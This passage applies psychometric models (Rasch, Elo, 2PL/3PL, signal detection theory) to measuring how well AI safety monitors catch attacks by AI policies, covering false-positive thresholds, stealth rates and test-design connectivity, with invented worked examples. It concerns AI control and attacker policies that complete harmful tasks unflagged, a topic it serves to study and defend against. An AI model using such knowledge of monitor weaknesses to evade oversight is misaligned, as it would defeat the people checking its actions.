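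We can apply the Bradley-Terry model to monitors by treating each transcript as a match that the monitor wins if it flags the attack. If the monitor's worth is e^θ and the attack's worth is e^b, the probability of a catch is e^θ / (e^θ + e^b). Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^θ gives the Rasch formula.

In an ordinary tournament, any two players can meet, but here monitors are matched only against attacks, never against each other. The formula for a match between two monitors still has a meaning, because it is identical to the conditional probability derived above. If exactly one of the two monitors catches an attack, the formula gives the probability that it was monitor 1.

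The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, uses the same curve with a different unit. For a monitor with rating R_m and an attack with rating R_a:

P(catch) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_m − R_a)/400))

A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, or ln 10 ≈ 2.303 logits, so one logit is 400 / 2.303, or about 174 points. The invented gap of 1.35 logits between monitors A and B is therefore about 234 points. In the study by Griffin and colleagues, the gap of 5.0 logits between the catch rates for policies A and D is about 870 points.

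Elo's system also has a rule for updating ratings after each match:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the win probability, and K sets the step size. Suppose a monitor rated 1600 meets an attack rated 1400, with K = 32. Its win probability is 76%, so it gains about 8 points for a catch and loses about 24 for a miss. The final ratings depend on K and on the order of the matches. That suits chess, where players improve or decline over time. For a fixed set of monitors and transcripts, fitting all the results at once and then converting the estimates to Elo points makes more sense.

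### Attacks that separate monitors more or less sharply

The Rasch model assumes that an extra logit of skill helps equally against every attack. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, drops this assumption by giving each attack a second number, its discrimination a:

P(catch) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a is large, the catch probability rises steeply around θ = b, so the attack separates monitors just below that level from monitors just above it. When a is close to zero, good and poor monitors catch the attack almost equally often. With a = 1 for every attack, the formula reduces to the Rasch model. Van der Linden's *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models* traces the 2PL to Frederic Lord's 1952 work, which used a slightly different curve. The logistic version appears in Allan Birnbaum's *Some Latent Trait Models*. Stanford AIMS Lab applies it to attacks on chatbots.

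Birnbaum found strong evidence that real test questions differ in discrimination. The data came from 3,805 people who took five tests of English. For each question, the testers had calculated how strongly a right answer correlated with the total score. These correlations varied about five times as much as chance would explain, and the middle 90% ranged from roughly 0.31 to 0.67.

Safety tests of language models show a similar spread. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the 2PL to six safety benchmarks. They rejected the Rasch model because some items separated safe from unsafe models much more sharply than others. Across the benchmarks, the standard deviation of the discriminations was between 46% and 97% of their mean. These figures may not carry over to monitors, because the benchmarks tested how chatbots respond to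 harmful requests and what they know. Still, equal discrimination should not be the default assumption.

With the extra parameter, the difference between two monitors' logits becomes a(θ₁ − θ₂), which depends on the attack. If their skills differ by 2, the gap is 1 logit for an attack with a = 0.5 and 4 logits for one with a = 2. The better monitor is still ahead on every attack, provided that a is positive, but specific objectivity no longer holds for the size of its lead. The plain total of catches is also no longer a sufficient statistic for a monitor's skill, so the evaluator must use a weighted total in which each catch counts in proportion to the attack's discrimination.

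Attacks no longer have a fixed order either. Suppose attack 1 has a = 0.5 and b = 0, and attack 2 has a = 2 and b = 0.5:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor with θ = −1 | 37.8% | 4.7% |
| Monitor with θ = 2 | 73.1% | 95.3% |

Attack 2 is harder for the weaker monitor and easier for the stronger one, although its b is higher for both.

Researchers disagree about what to do when items differ in discrimination. Followers of Rasch prefer to remove the items that don't fit so as to preserve a common unit, while others prefer the 2PL because discarding items also discards information. A study with three monitors could hardly estimate a separate discrimination for every transcript, whereas Spagliardi and colleagues had results from 29 to 82 models per benchmark. Such a study could more realistically give all the transcripts from one policy the same discrimination.

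### Terms for the task and the red team

An attack's strength may depend on the policy, the task and the red team that ran it. A many-facet Rasch model gives each of these its own term:

logit P(catch) = θ − b − t − r

Here b is the policy's strength, t is how much harder the task makes detection, and r is how much the red team adds. John Michael Linacre developed models of this kind for exams in which the score depends on the candidate, the question and the examiner's severity. In *On Specific Objectivity*, Rasch had already begun to extend specific objectivity to more than two factors.

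Suppose a monitor has a skill of 2, the policy has a strength of 0.5, the task adds 0.8 and the red team adds −0.3. The logit is 2 − 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 1, so the catch probability is 73%. A more effective red team with r = 0.7 would reduce the logit to 0 and the probability to 50%. The difference between two monitors' logits is still θ₁ − θ₂ if they read attacks with the same policy, task and red team, because the other terms cancel.

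Using separate terms for policies and tasks lets evaluators pool results. Four policies on 30 tasks make 120 combinations, and estimating a strength for each would require many transcripts per combination. The model replaces these 120 strengths with 4 policy terms and 30 task terms by assuming that a policy's advantage is the same on every task. Griffin and colleagues found that the ranking of their policies changed with the task and the monitor, so the separate terms would be at best an approximation for their data. An evaluator can add terms for particular combinations, but estimating them would require more transcripts.

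### A two-step model for completion and detection

The models so far describe whether a monitor flags an attack. The stealth rate also depends on whether the attack reached its harmful goal. A two-step model keeps these questions apart:

P(goal reached) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − d)))

P(catch, if goal reached) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

P(goal reached and not flagged) = P(goal reached) × (1 − P(catch, if goal reached))

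In the first step, c is the policy's ability to complete harmful tasks and d is the difficulty of the given task. The second step applies the Rasch model only to completed attacks. A policy can have a high c and a low b, so it usually reaches its goal but is easy to catch.

A one-step model fitted to stealth rates would not separate failed attacks from detected ones. In the first section's example, the stealth rate fell from 8% to 2% only because fewer attacks reached their goal. A one-step model would represent that drop of 1.45 logits as a better monitor or a more easily detected attack.

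Even when every monitor sees the same attempts, a comparison of their stealth rates still depends on how capable the attacker was. Suppose one monitor misses 50% of completed attacks and another misses 10%, a difference of 2.20 logits. If every attempt reaches its goal, the stealth rates are also 50% and 10%. If only 20% do, the stealth rates are 10% and 2%, which are 1.69 logits apart. The comparison has therefore lost specific objectivity, and applying the Rasch model to completed attacks alone restores it.

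Birnbaum's chapter combines two steps in a similar way for multiple-choice exams. A candidate either knows the answer, with a probability that depends on ability, or guesses, with a fixed probability of being right. A monitor that flags some transcripts regardless of their content would also catch some attacks by luck, which is one reason to model its false alarms too.

To fit the two steps separately, evaluators need to know how many attempts reached their goal and how many of those the monitor flagged. A published stealth rate without the completion rate is not enough. Evaluators should also keep the task terms in the second step, because otherwise a policy that completes only the tasks on which attacks are easy to detect will look weaker than a policy that completes all of them.

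### The catch rate as an average over attacks

The Rasch formula gives the probability of catching one attack. A study's expected catch rate is the average of these probabilities over all n attacks in its test set:

expected catch rate = (1/n) × Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − bᵢ)))

The sum runs over the attacks, and bᵢ is the strength of attack i. For a mix of a few known types, the evaluator can multiply each type's catch probability by its share of the set and add the results. If 80% of the attacks are weak, 10% medium and 10% strong, monitor 2 in the first table has an expected catch rate of 0.8 × 95.3% + 0.1 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 26.9%, or 86%. If 80% are strong and the other two types make up 10% each, its expected rate is 38%, although its skill is still 1.

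The calculation also works in reverse. For any given mix of attacks, the expected catch rate rises with θ, so each rate corresponds to exactly one value of θ. An evaluator who knows the strengths of the attacks can work out θ = 1 from the 38% and then predict 86% for the easier mix. Knowing the strengths is difficult because they cannot be worked out from a single monitor's catch rate.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) develop the same idea for language model benchmarks. They treat a benchmark's score as a curve of performance against difficulty, averaged over the benchmark's mix of items. They also prove that if the gap between two models changes by at most L for each unit of difficulty, then replacing one mix with another changes their average gap by at most L times the distance between the mixes. That distance is how far the items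 must move along the difficulty scale, on average, to turn one mix into the other.

In the Rasch model, a monitor's catch probability falls by at most 25 percentage points per logit of attack strength, so the gap between two monitors cannot change faster than that either. If two attack sets differ in strength by half a logit, the gap between the monitors' catch rates can change by at most 12.5 points from one set to the other.

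Sun and colleagues also show that changing the mix of easy and hard items can reverse a ranking, even when both models answer the same items. This can happen only if the models' performance curves cross, with one model better on easy items and the other better on hard ones. In the Rasch model, two monitors' curves never cross, because the monitor with the higher θ is more likely to catch any given attack. If two monitors repeatedly swap ranks when the evaluator changes the mix of attacks for both, and sampling error cannot explain the swaps, a single skill number for each monitor is not enough.

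## False alarms and the monitor's flagging threshold

The Rasch model and its relatives use only the attack transcripts, so a monitor that flags everything would get an unlimited skill estimate. One monitor may catch more attacks than another because it recognises them better, or only because it flags more readily. To tell which, evaluators need harmless transcripts and a theory of how a monitor decides what to flag.

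### Two distributions and a threshold

Signal detection theory grew out of studies of people who watched military displays. In *Scoring a YES/NO vocabulary test*, Meara gives the example of an operator who has to report enemy submarines. The operator can miss a submarine or report one that isn't there.

When applied to monitors, the theory assumes that the monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score. Scores for harmless transcripts vary around one average, and scores for attacks vary around a higher one. The two distributions overlap because some harmless work looks suspicious and some attacks look ordinary. The monitor flags a transcript when its score exceeds a threshold. The catch rate is the share of attacks that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The two distributions are further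 apart for a more skilled monitor.

In the standard version, both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is d' ("d prime"):

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-positive rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(5%) is −1.645. If the harmless average is 0, the attack average is d' and the threshold is τ, then z(false-positive rate) = −τ and z(catch rate) = d' − τ. The formula works because subtracting the first from the second cancels τ and leaves d'.

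Take two new invented monitors, again called A and B, that read the same attacks and the same harmless transcripts:

| | Catch rate | False-positive rate | z(catch rate) | z(false-positive rate) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 80% | 5% | 0.842 | −1.645 | 2.49 |
| Monitor B | 90% | 20% | 1.282 | −0.842 | 2.12 |

Monitor B catches more attacks than monitor A, despite its lower d', because its threshold is only 0.84 standard deviations above the harmless average, compared with 1.64 for monitor A.

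The formula fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to count zero flags as half a flag. A monitor with no false positives in 100 harmless transcripts then gets a rate of 0.5%, and one with none in 1,000 gets 0.05%. If their catch rates are equal, the second monitor's d' is 0.71 higher solely because it was tested on more harmless transcripts.

### The ROC curve

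Each threshold gives one pair of rates. Plotting the catch rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. If the two distributions are normal and equally wide, d' determines the whole curve, so we can calculate what each monitor would catch at other thresholds:

| False-positive rate | Monitor A catches | Monitor B catches |
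|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 42% |
| 5% | 80% | 68% |
| 10% | 89% | 80% |
| 20% | 95% | 90% |

At a 5% false positive rate, monitor B would catch about 68% of attacks, 12 percentage points fewer than monitor A. Monitor A's catch rate in the table ranges from 56% to 95% without any change in its skill.

### The guessing correction

An older way to allow for false positives treats them as guesses:

corrected catch rate = (catch rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate)

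This gives 0.75 / 0.95 = 0.79 for monitor A and 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 for monitor B. B therefore scores higher under the correction, but A has the higher d' on the same four numbers.

The correction assumes that the monitor recognises and flags an attack with probability q, and flags an attack it doesn't recognise with probability g. The catch rate is therefore q + (1 − q)g. Harmless transcripts contain no attack to recognise, so the false-positive rate is g. Solving the catch-rate equation for q gives the formula above.

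The disagreement is about how much monitor B gains from flagging readily. If its false positives are random flags, they fall at random on attacks too. On that assumption, monitor B fails to recognise 12.5% of attacks and flags a fifth of those by chance, which adds only 2.5 percentage points to its catch rate. In signal detection theory, a false positive is a harmless transcript that looked suspicious enough to flag. A threshold low enough to flag many of these also catches many borderline attacks. On this account, 22 of the 90 points in monitor B's catch rate come from using a looser threshold than the one that gives 5% false positives.

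Researchers on memory often use yet another score, the catch rate minus the false-positive rate. Güsten, Berron and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of item heterogeneity in dichotomous recognition memory data*, derive it from a model with guessing on both sides. A person recognises some old items as old and some new items as new, and guesses on the rest. Each set of assumptions predicts a different catch rate for monitor B at a stricter threshold:

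| Assumption | Score for A | Score for B | B's predicted catch rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two normal distributions of equal width | 2.49 | 2.12 | 68% |
| Monitor recognises some attacks, guesses on the rest | 0.79 | 0.875 | 88% |
| Monitor recognises some attacks and some harmless transcripts, guesses on the rest | 0.75 | 0.70 | 75% |

The choice of correction for false alarms can change a score a great deal. Meara's paper concerns tests in which language learners mark the words they know in a list that mixes real words with invented ones such as "potomite". For a learner who marks 90% of the real words and 25% of the invented ones, Meara's preferred method estimates a vocabulary of about 585 words out of 1,000, while the guessing correction estimates 867. Meara's method uses areas on the ROC plot and doesn't assume normal distributions.

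### Matching the false-positive rates

An evaluator who has the suspicion scores doesn't have to choose between these assumptions. They can raise monitor B's threshold until it flags 5% of the harmless transcripts, then count the attacks it still catches. A catch rate near 68% would support signal detection theory, and one near 88% would support the guessing model. The evaluator can compare the measured rate with monitor A's 80% without relying on either model. METR gets this advantage by setting every monitor's threshold at 5% false positives.

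The measurement is worth making even for someone who accepts signal detection theory, because which monitor ranks higher can also depend on the assumption that attack scores and harmless scores are equally spread out. Attacks of very different strength will have widely scattered scores. If monitor B's attack scores have twice the standard deviation of its harmless scores, its observed 90% catch rate at 20% false positives implies a catch rate of 81% at 5% false positives, slightly more than monitor A's. The spreads can't be determined from one pair of rates, but they can be from the full ROC curve. Plotting the full curves also shows whether those of two monitors cross, in which case the monitor that is better at 5% false positives may be worse at 1%.

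The sample of harmless transcripts limits how accurately false-positive rates can be matched. If a threshold flags five of 100 harmless transcripts, its true false-positive rate could easily be 3% or 7%. Monitor A catches 73% of attacks at a 3% rate and 84% at a 7% rate.

If a monitor answers only yes or no, an evaluator can show it one attack and one harmless transcript and ask which is the attack. The result doesn't depend on a flagging threshold. Under the assumptions behind d', monitor A would choose correctly 96% of the time and monitor B 93%, which are also the areas under their ROC curves. *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* (Chris Bradley and Robert Massof, 2019) extends signal detection theory to forced choices between items of unknown difficulty, and applies it to face perception in people with impaired vision. Forced choice measures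 how well a monitor separates attacks from harmless transcripts overall, but a developer who can tolerate only 1% false positives needs to know what share of attacks the monitor catches at that rate.

### The lower asymptote of the 3PL model

Psychometrics has its own model of guessing. The three-parameter logistic model, or 3PL, adds a floor c to the two-parameter model. *Optimal item calibration in the context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test* (2024) applies it to multiple-choice questions in this form:

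P(right answer) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

As ability falls, the probability of a right answer approaches c instead of zero. For a question with four options, c might be about 25%. In a monitor evaluation, c would be the probability that the monitor flags an attack in which it recognises nothing. The false-positive rate is the natural estimate of c.

Subtracting c from both sides of the 3PL equation and dividing by 1 − c gives the guessing correction, so the 3PL makes the same assumption. With a = 1 and c set to each monitor's false-positive rate, monitor A's skill exceeds the attacks' strength by 1.32 logits and monitor B's by 1.95, so the 3PL also ranks B higher. The monitor case differs in that the flagging threshold is a property of the monitor, while c in the 3PL is a property of the question.

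Attack transcripts alone provide little information about the floor. A monitor with a 90% catch rate could be one that never guesses and whose skill exceeds attack strength by 2.20 logits, or one that flags half of what it doesn't recognise and whose skill exceeds attack strength by only 1.39. *Sequential Estimation in Item Calibration with A Two-Stage Design* (2012) explains that estimating c, the equivalent floor for exams, requires people of very low ability, who are rare among test-takers. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, describes the bottom of the usual ability scale as "approached, never occupied". For a monitor, the equivalent of these test-takers would be attacks so strong that it caught them only by luck.

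Even unlimited data may not determine the item parameters of a three-parameter logistic (3PL) model. *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model* (2009) shows that a Rasch model and a 3PL can fit the same data equally well but imply very different interpretations. In *On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model* (2015), San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx presented a theorem that the data do not determine the 3PL's item parameters when each person's ability is a separate unknown. A reply in the same journal disputed the theorem the next year.

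Harmless transcripts largely remove the problem if the guessing model is right. They contain no attack, so the share that the monitor flags measures the floor directly. Knowing one value can help determine others. For a simpler model, with guessing but equal discriminations, San Martín, Rolin and Castro (2013) proved in *Identification of the 1PL Model with Guessing Parameter* that fixing one question's difficulty and guessing parameter is enough to determine those of all the other questions. The known question determines each person's ability, and these abilities then determine the remaining parameters.

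Evaluators can also test whether the floor holds for a given monitor. Under the guessing model, no attack can have a catch rate below the false-positive rate. Signal detection theory allows lower catch rates, because an attack may look more ordinary than the average harmless transcript. If a monitor flags 5% of harmless transcripts but reliably flags only 1% of the attacks from some policy, the guessing model is wrong for that monitor.

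### Skill and threshold in one model

Signal detection theory fits easily into the Rasch model. Each monitor gets a threshold τ as well as a skill θ:

logit P(flag an attack) = θ − b − τ

logit P(flag a harmless transcript) = h − τ

Here h is how suspicious the harmless transcript looks, and it averages 0. The logistic curve replaces the normal one, so all quantities are in logits.

In attack data, θ and τ appear only as the difference θ − τ. Adding 1 to both leaves every catch probability unchanged, so a Rasch model fitted to attacks alone reports this difference and calls it skill. The harmless transcripts separate the two, because they depend on τ and not on θ. If for simplicity all the attacks are equally strong and all the harmless transcripts have h = 0, the invented monitors come out as follows:

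| | θ − b − τ (attacks only) | τ (harmless transcripts) | θ − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 1.39 | 2.94 | 4.33 |
| Monitor B | 2.20 | 1.39 | 3.58 |

With attacks alone, monitor B appears 0.81 logits more skilled. With the thresholds in the model, monitor A is ahead by 0.75.

Estimates of attack strength also depend on the monitors' flagging thresholds. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) notes that when people judge whether two photographs show the same person, the measured difficulty of a pair depends on how readily they answer "same". Similarly, if all the monitors in a study have strict thresholds, the attacks will look stronger than they are.

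Güsten and colleagues built a joint model for memory tests in which people say whether they have seen a picture before. In the model, the probability of recognising an item follows the Rasch model, and each person has a separate tendency to guess "old". They simulated 100 people answering 50 items, half old and half new, under nine combinations of difficulty and bias. The joint model's ability estimates had an average correlation of 0.885 with the true abilities, compared with 0.857 for the Rasch model alone. The gap was wider on difficult tests (0.852 versus 0.794). The joint model had an advantage because the simulated data were generated from it, but it also predicted held-out answers better in real data from 1,554 adults.

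This model treats bias as a property of the person, which suits monitors, but its guessing step suits them less well. It assumes that a person who recognises a new item as new will never call it old, whatever their bias. A monitor with a recognition probability of 0.70 could therefore flag at most 30% of harmless transcripts, yet an evaluator can make any monitor flag everything by setting its threshold low enough. Güsten and colleagues contrast their model with earlier ones by Thomas and DeCarlo that combine item response theory with signal detection theory. In Thomas's version, an extreme bias can override any amount of skill, which is more realistic for a monitor with an adjustable threshold.

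### What a yes/no flag discards

Suppose two monitors flag at a score of 0.5 and both miss the same attack, one with a score of 0.49 and the other with 0.02. The two misses look identical if we record only flags, but the scores show that the first monitor would have caught the attack at a slightly lower threshold.

A joint model can use this information by giving each monitor a series of thresholds in place of one:

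logit P(score of at least k on an attack) = θ − b − τₖ

The same thresholds apply to harmless transcripts, with h in place of θ − b. Each monitor has its own series of thresholds, because a score of 0.7 may mean something quite different from one monitor to another.

Graded scores can also be used to test the model's assumptions. A yes/no test yields two rates, just enough to calculate d' and one threshold, so the model fits perfectly even if its assumptions are wrong. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) uses data from a memory experiment in which 48 people rated their confidence on a six-point scale. Six points give five thresholds, and therefore five pairs of rates for each person. The model has seven unknowns (five thresholds, the distance between the distributions and their relative width), so the ten rates leave three degrees of freedom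 for testing its fit. Meara cites a 1977 study of word recognition in which yes/no judgements were also much less reliable than ratings.

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Ensembles using Item Response Theory* (2021) is a precedent for modeling continuous scores. It uses a latent-trait model for continuous responses to analyze the scores that anomaly detection algorithms give. Earlier versions of the model removed items with negative discrimination, on which better algorithms tend to score lower, but this version keeps them.

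Scores are less informative when a monitor uses only a few values. For example, if 3% of harmless transcripts score above 0.8 and another 6% score exactly 0.8, the evaluator can set a false-positive rate of 3% or 9% but not 5%, unless the monitor flags a random subset of the transcripts that score 0.8.

### When the harmless transcripts differ

A false-positive rate depends on the harmless transcripts in the test, just as a catch rate depends on the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities, and the same applies to false-positive rates. Two studies that both report "5% false positives" may therefore have set very different thresholds.

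Suppose a second study tests monitor A on the same attacks but takes its harmless transcripts from jobs that involve changing security settings. These transcripts score one standard deviation higher on average than the first study's, so monitor A would flag 26% of them at the old threshold. To return to 5%, the evaluators have to raise the threshold by one standard deviation, which lowers the catch rate from 80% to 44%. Monitor A's d' falls from 2.49 to 1.49. Both drops come from the change in harmless transcripts, even though the two studies report the same false-positive rate.

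A monitor's d' can also be too high. If the harmless transcripts come from simpler tasks than the attacks, the monitor may give them low scores because the tasks look different. Evaluators can reduce this risk by drawing both kinds of transcript from the same tasks.

Designers of vocabulary tests have had this problem with invented words. Meara observed that nearly all false alarms fall on a limited set of them. Zhang, Liu and Ai (2020), in *Pseudowords and guessing in the Yes/No format vocabulary test*, matched the invented words to the real ones in their linguistic properties and tested 105 students. The students' false alarms correlated above 0.80 with how often they guessed on real words, so the invented words measured guessing. However, Stubbe and Stewart (2012) report that earlier research found little evidence that the usual correction formulas work, and they propose a regression model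 instead.

The joint model represents differences between harmless transcripts with h. Two studies can estimate h on a common scale only if they share some harmless transcripts or run some of the same monitors at unchanged thresholds. Sharing attacks is not enough, because the second study of monitor A used the same attacks and still measured a d' one standard deviation lower.

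## Which test designs let skill and strength be told apart

In the first section, monitor A caught 90% of attack set 1 and monitor B caught 70% of attack set 2. Three rankings of the monitors were consistent with these results. Suppose both studies set their 5% false-positive rate on the same harmless transcripts, so the monitors have equal thresholds and only skill and attack strength remain unknown. The Rasch model then shows which extra test would settle the ranking.

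### Solving the puzzle

Suppose for simplicity that all the attacks in a set are equally strong, with strengths b₁ and b₂. In logits, the two results are:

θ_A − b₁ = 2.20

θ_B − b₂ = 0.85

These two equations contain four unknowns. Subtracting the lower one from the upper one gives:

θ_A − θ_B = 1.35 − (b₂ − b₁)

If the sets are equally hard, monitor A is better by 1.35 logits. If set 2 is 1.35 logits harder, the monitors are equally good, and if it is harder than that, monitor B is better.

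Now suppose an evaluator also runs monitor A on set 2, and it catches 55%, or 0.20 logits. This adds an equation but no new unknown:

θ_A − b₂ = 0.20

Monitor A's logit drops from 2.20 on set 1 to 0.20 on set 2, so set 2 is 2.00 logits harder. A's logit on set 1 is 1.35 higher than monitor B's logit of 0.85 on set 2. Subtracting the difference in difficulty gives 1.35 − 2.00 = −0.65, so B is better by 0.65 logits. On set 1, B's logit should be 0.85 + 2.00 = 2.85, a catch rate of about 94.5%.

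Monitor B caught 70% of the attacks in set 2 and monitor A caught 55%, so ranking them on that set requires no model. The model is used to predict how B would do on set 1, which the evaluator can test by running B on that set. If B caught only 80% of set 1, A would be better on set 1 and B on set 2, and a single skill number could not describe either monitor.

A third monitor can also link the two tests, without rerunning A or B. Suppose monitor C catches 80% of set 1 and 35% of set 2. These rates are 1.39 and −0.62 in logits, so set 2 is again 2.0 logits harder. Monitor C must use the same language model, prompt and threshold in both tests. Otherwise a change in the monitor would look like a difference between the attacks.

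### No natural zero

Even with the extra result, the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data from a given design would determine it uniquely. Here θ_B − θ_A is identifiable, but θ_A and θ_B individually are not. Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model*, give two equivalent ways to fix the zero point: setting one value to 0 or making all the values sum to 0.

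The choice is harmless as long as evaluators compare monitors with monitors and attackers with attackers. It causes trouble when they use the same language model in both roles and ask whether it is better at monitoring or at attacking. Evaluators who pool several test environments often give each one its own term e:

logit P(catch) = θ − b + e

Adding 1 to every e and subtracting 1 from every θ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The table shows two sets of values for two invented language models in one environment. Both sets fit the same data equally well.

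| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model X as monitor (θ) | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Model Y as monitor (θ) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Model X as attacker (b) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model Y as attacker (b) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Environment (e) | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| X: monitor minus attacker | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Y: monitor minus attacker | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Model X has a 62% chance of catching its own attacks in both versions, yet it appears to be a better monitor than attacker in version 1 and a worse one in version 2. Comparisons within a role are the same in both versions, with Y ahead of X by 1.0 as a monitor and by 0.3 as an attacker. Monitor rating minus attacker rating is therefore 0.7 higher for Y than for X in both. Evaluators can use this difference to ask whether monitoring improves faster than attacking as models improve, but "monitoring is ahead" has no meaning until they choose a zero. If they set the average for each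 role at 1000 rating points, a model rated 1050 as a monitor and 1000 as an attacker is above the average monitor and level with the average attacker, so the 50-point gap depends on which other models are in the test.

In a single environment, evaluators can drop the environment term e, so a monitor whose skill θ equals the attacker's strength b catches 50% of attacks. The point where θ equals b still depends on the false-positive rate, because every monitor catches fewer attacks at a stricter threshold.

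Sports statisticians have a similar problem with home advantage. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) describes a model with one home effect for the whole league. The data can determine this effect because every team plays both at home and away, and the model assumes its underlying strength is the same in both. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes a version that treats each team as two competitors, one at home and one away. Monitor evaluations are closer to this version, since a language model that monitors well may not attack well.

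### Connected and disconnected designs

In a connected design, shared monitors or shared attacks link every result to every other. The design below is connected, although it leaves out more than half of the possible tests:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | tested | tested | – | – |
| Monitor B | – | tested | tested | – |
| Monitor C | – | – | tested | tested |
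| Monitor D | – | – | – | tested |

This one has an extra test but is disconnected:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | tested | tested | – | – |
| Monitor B | tested | tested | – | – |
| Monitor C | – | – | tested | tested |
| Monitor D | – | – | tested | tested |

We can check a design by starting with any monitor, marking the attack sets it read, then marking every other monitor that read one of those sets, and repeating until there is nothing new to mark. In the upper table, this reaches every monitor and attack set. In the lower table, it stops after monitors A and B and sets 1 and 2. Adding the same number to the skills of monitors C and D and to the strengths of sets 3 and 4 would leave all eight catch probabilities unchanged, so C's lead over A could be any number. Testing A on set 3 would be enough to connect the two groups.

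Disconnected designs can arise by accident. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, describes an exam in which two raters mark each candidate and are supposed to change partners between sessions. If the pairs never change, no candidate links one pair to another, and a severe pair of raters can't be told apart from a weak group of candidates. The same problem arises if each AI developer tests only its own monitors, and only on its own attacks.

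Disconnected data do not produce the usual warning signs of a poor analysis. Winsteps' *Subset detection = Yes*, a help page for the Rasch analysis program Facets, explains that infinitely many sets of estimates fit such data equally well. According to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, the standard errors and fit statistics are also the same across these sets. A program can therefore rank all four monitors in the lower table, with small standard errors, even though the order of the two halves is arbitrary.

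The minimum number of tests in a connected design is the number of monitors plus the number of attack sets, minus one. For four monitors and four sets, that is seven, the number in the upper table. Seven tests determine the seven differences exactly, so none are left over to check the model. Testing monitor D on set 1 would close the chain into a loop and provide one check, as testing B on set 1 did in the puzzle. Running all 16 tests would provide nine checks.

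Large designs can be very sparse. Peng and colleagues proved that when each person answers a random selection of the questions, the estimates converge on the true values as the numbers of people and questions grow together, even if each person answers only a constant multiple of ln(r)/r of the questions, where r is the number of people. The proof assumes that abilities and difficulties stay within a fixed range. For 1,000 people, ln(r)/r is about 0.7%. Much below that share, a random design will probably be disconnected. Monitor evaluations usually involve only a few monitors, so evaluators would do better to plan the links than to leave them to chance.

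Requiring a minimum number of tests per monitor does not guarantee a link between monitors. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulates security systems and six types of attack. "Fake Secure" faces only the three easiest types and "True Secure" faces the four hardest, so they share one type, as monitors A and B did after the extra test. The simulation assigns attack types to the remaining systems at random, with at least two types per system and at least three systems per type. These minimums alone would allow a disconnected design in which three systems face only types 1 and 2 and three others face only types 3 and 4.

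### Catches and misses on both sides

A connected design can still fail to produce finite estimates. Suppose monitor A had caught all of set 2 in the puzzle instead of 55%. The model fits a catch rate of 100% best when the monitor's lead over the attacks is infinite. A missed some of set 1 and B missed some of set 2, so the best fit would make set 2 infinitely weaker than set 1 and A infinitely better than B. We could then estimate only the direction of these differences, not their size.

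Lester Ford worked out in 1957 when the Bradley-Terry model has finite estimates. As Butler and Whelan explain it, finite estimates exist unless the teams can be divided into two groups such that one group won every game between them. This exception includes disconnected designs, where two groups never met, because neither group lost a game to the other. Hunter shows that when one group won every game against the other, doubling the worth of every team in the winning group always makes the observed results more probable, so no finite set of values is the best.

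*On the Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum-Likelihood Estimates in the Rasch Model* (Fischer, 1981) established the corresponding condition for the Rasch model, including for incomplete data. The condition can be checked for monitors by drawing an arrow from each monitor to every attack it caught, and from each attack to every monitor that missed it. The estimates are finite and, apart from the choice of zero, unique if the arrows lead, directly or through others, from any monitor or attack to any other.

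Violations can be hard to spot. The table below adapts an example of Linacre's to monitors:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| Monitor 2 | caught | caught | caught | missed |
| Monitor 3 | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| Monitor 4 | caught | missed | missed | missed |

Every monitor and every attack has both catches and misses. But monitors 1 and 2 caught attacks 1 and 2 every time, and monitors 3 and 4 never caught attacks 3 or 4, so the data show that monitors 1 and 2 are better than monitors 3 and 4, but not by how much. A single exception to this pattern, such as monitor 4 catching attack 3, would make the estimated gap finite.

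Linacre found such a split in a much-analysed set of Olympic figure skating scores, after overlooking it for ten years. On a scale of 0 to 60, the top five performances received only 58s and 59s, and none of the other 75 received more than 58. The software needed more than 700 passes through the data, while most data sets take about 20, so slow convergence is one sign that an evaluator should look for a split.

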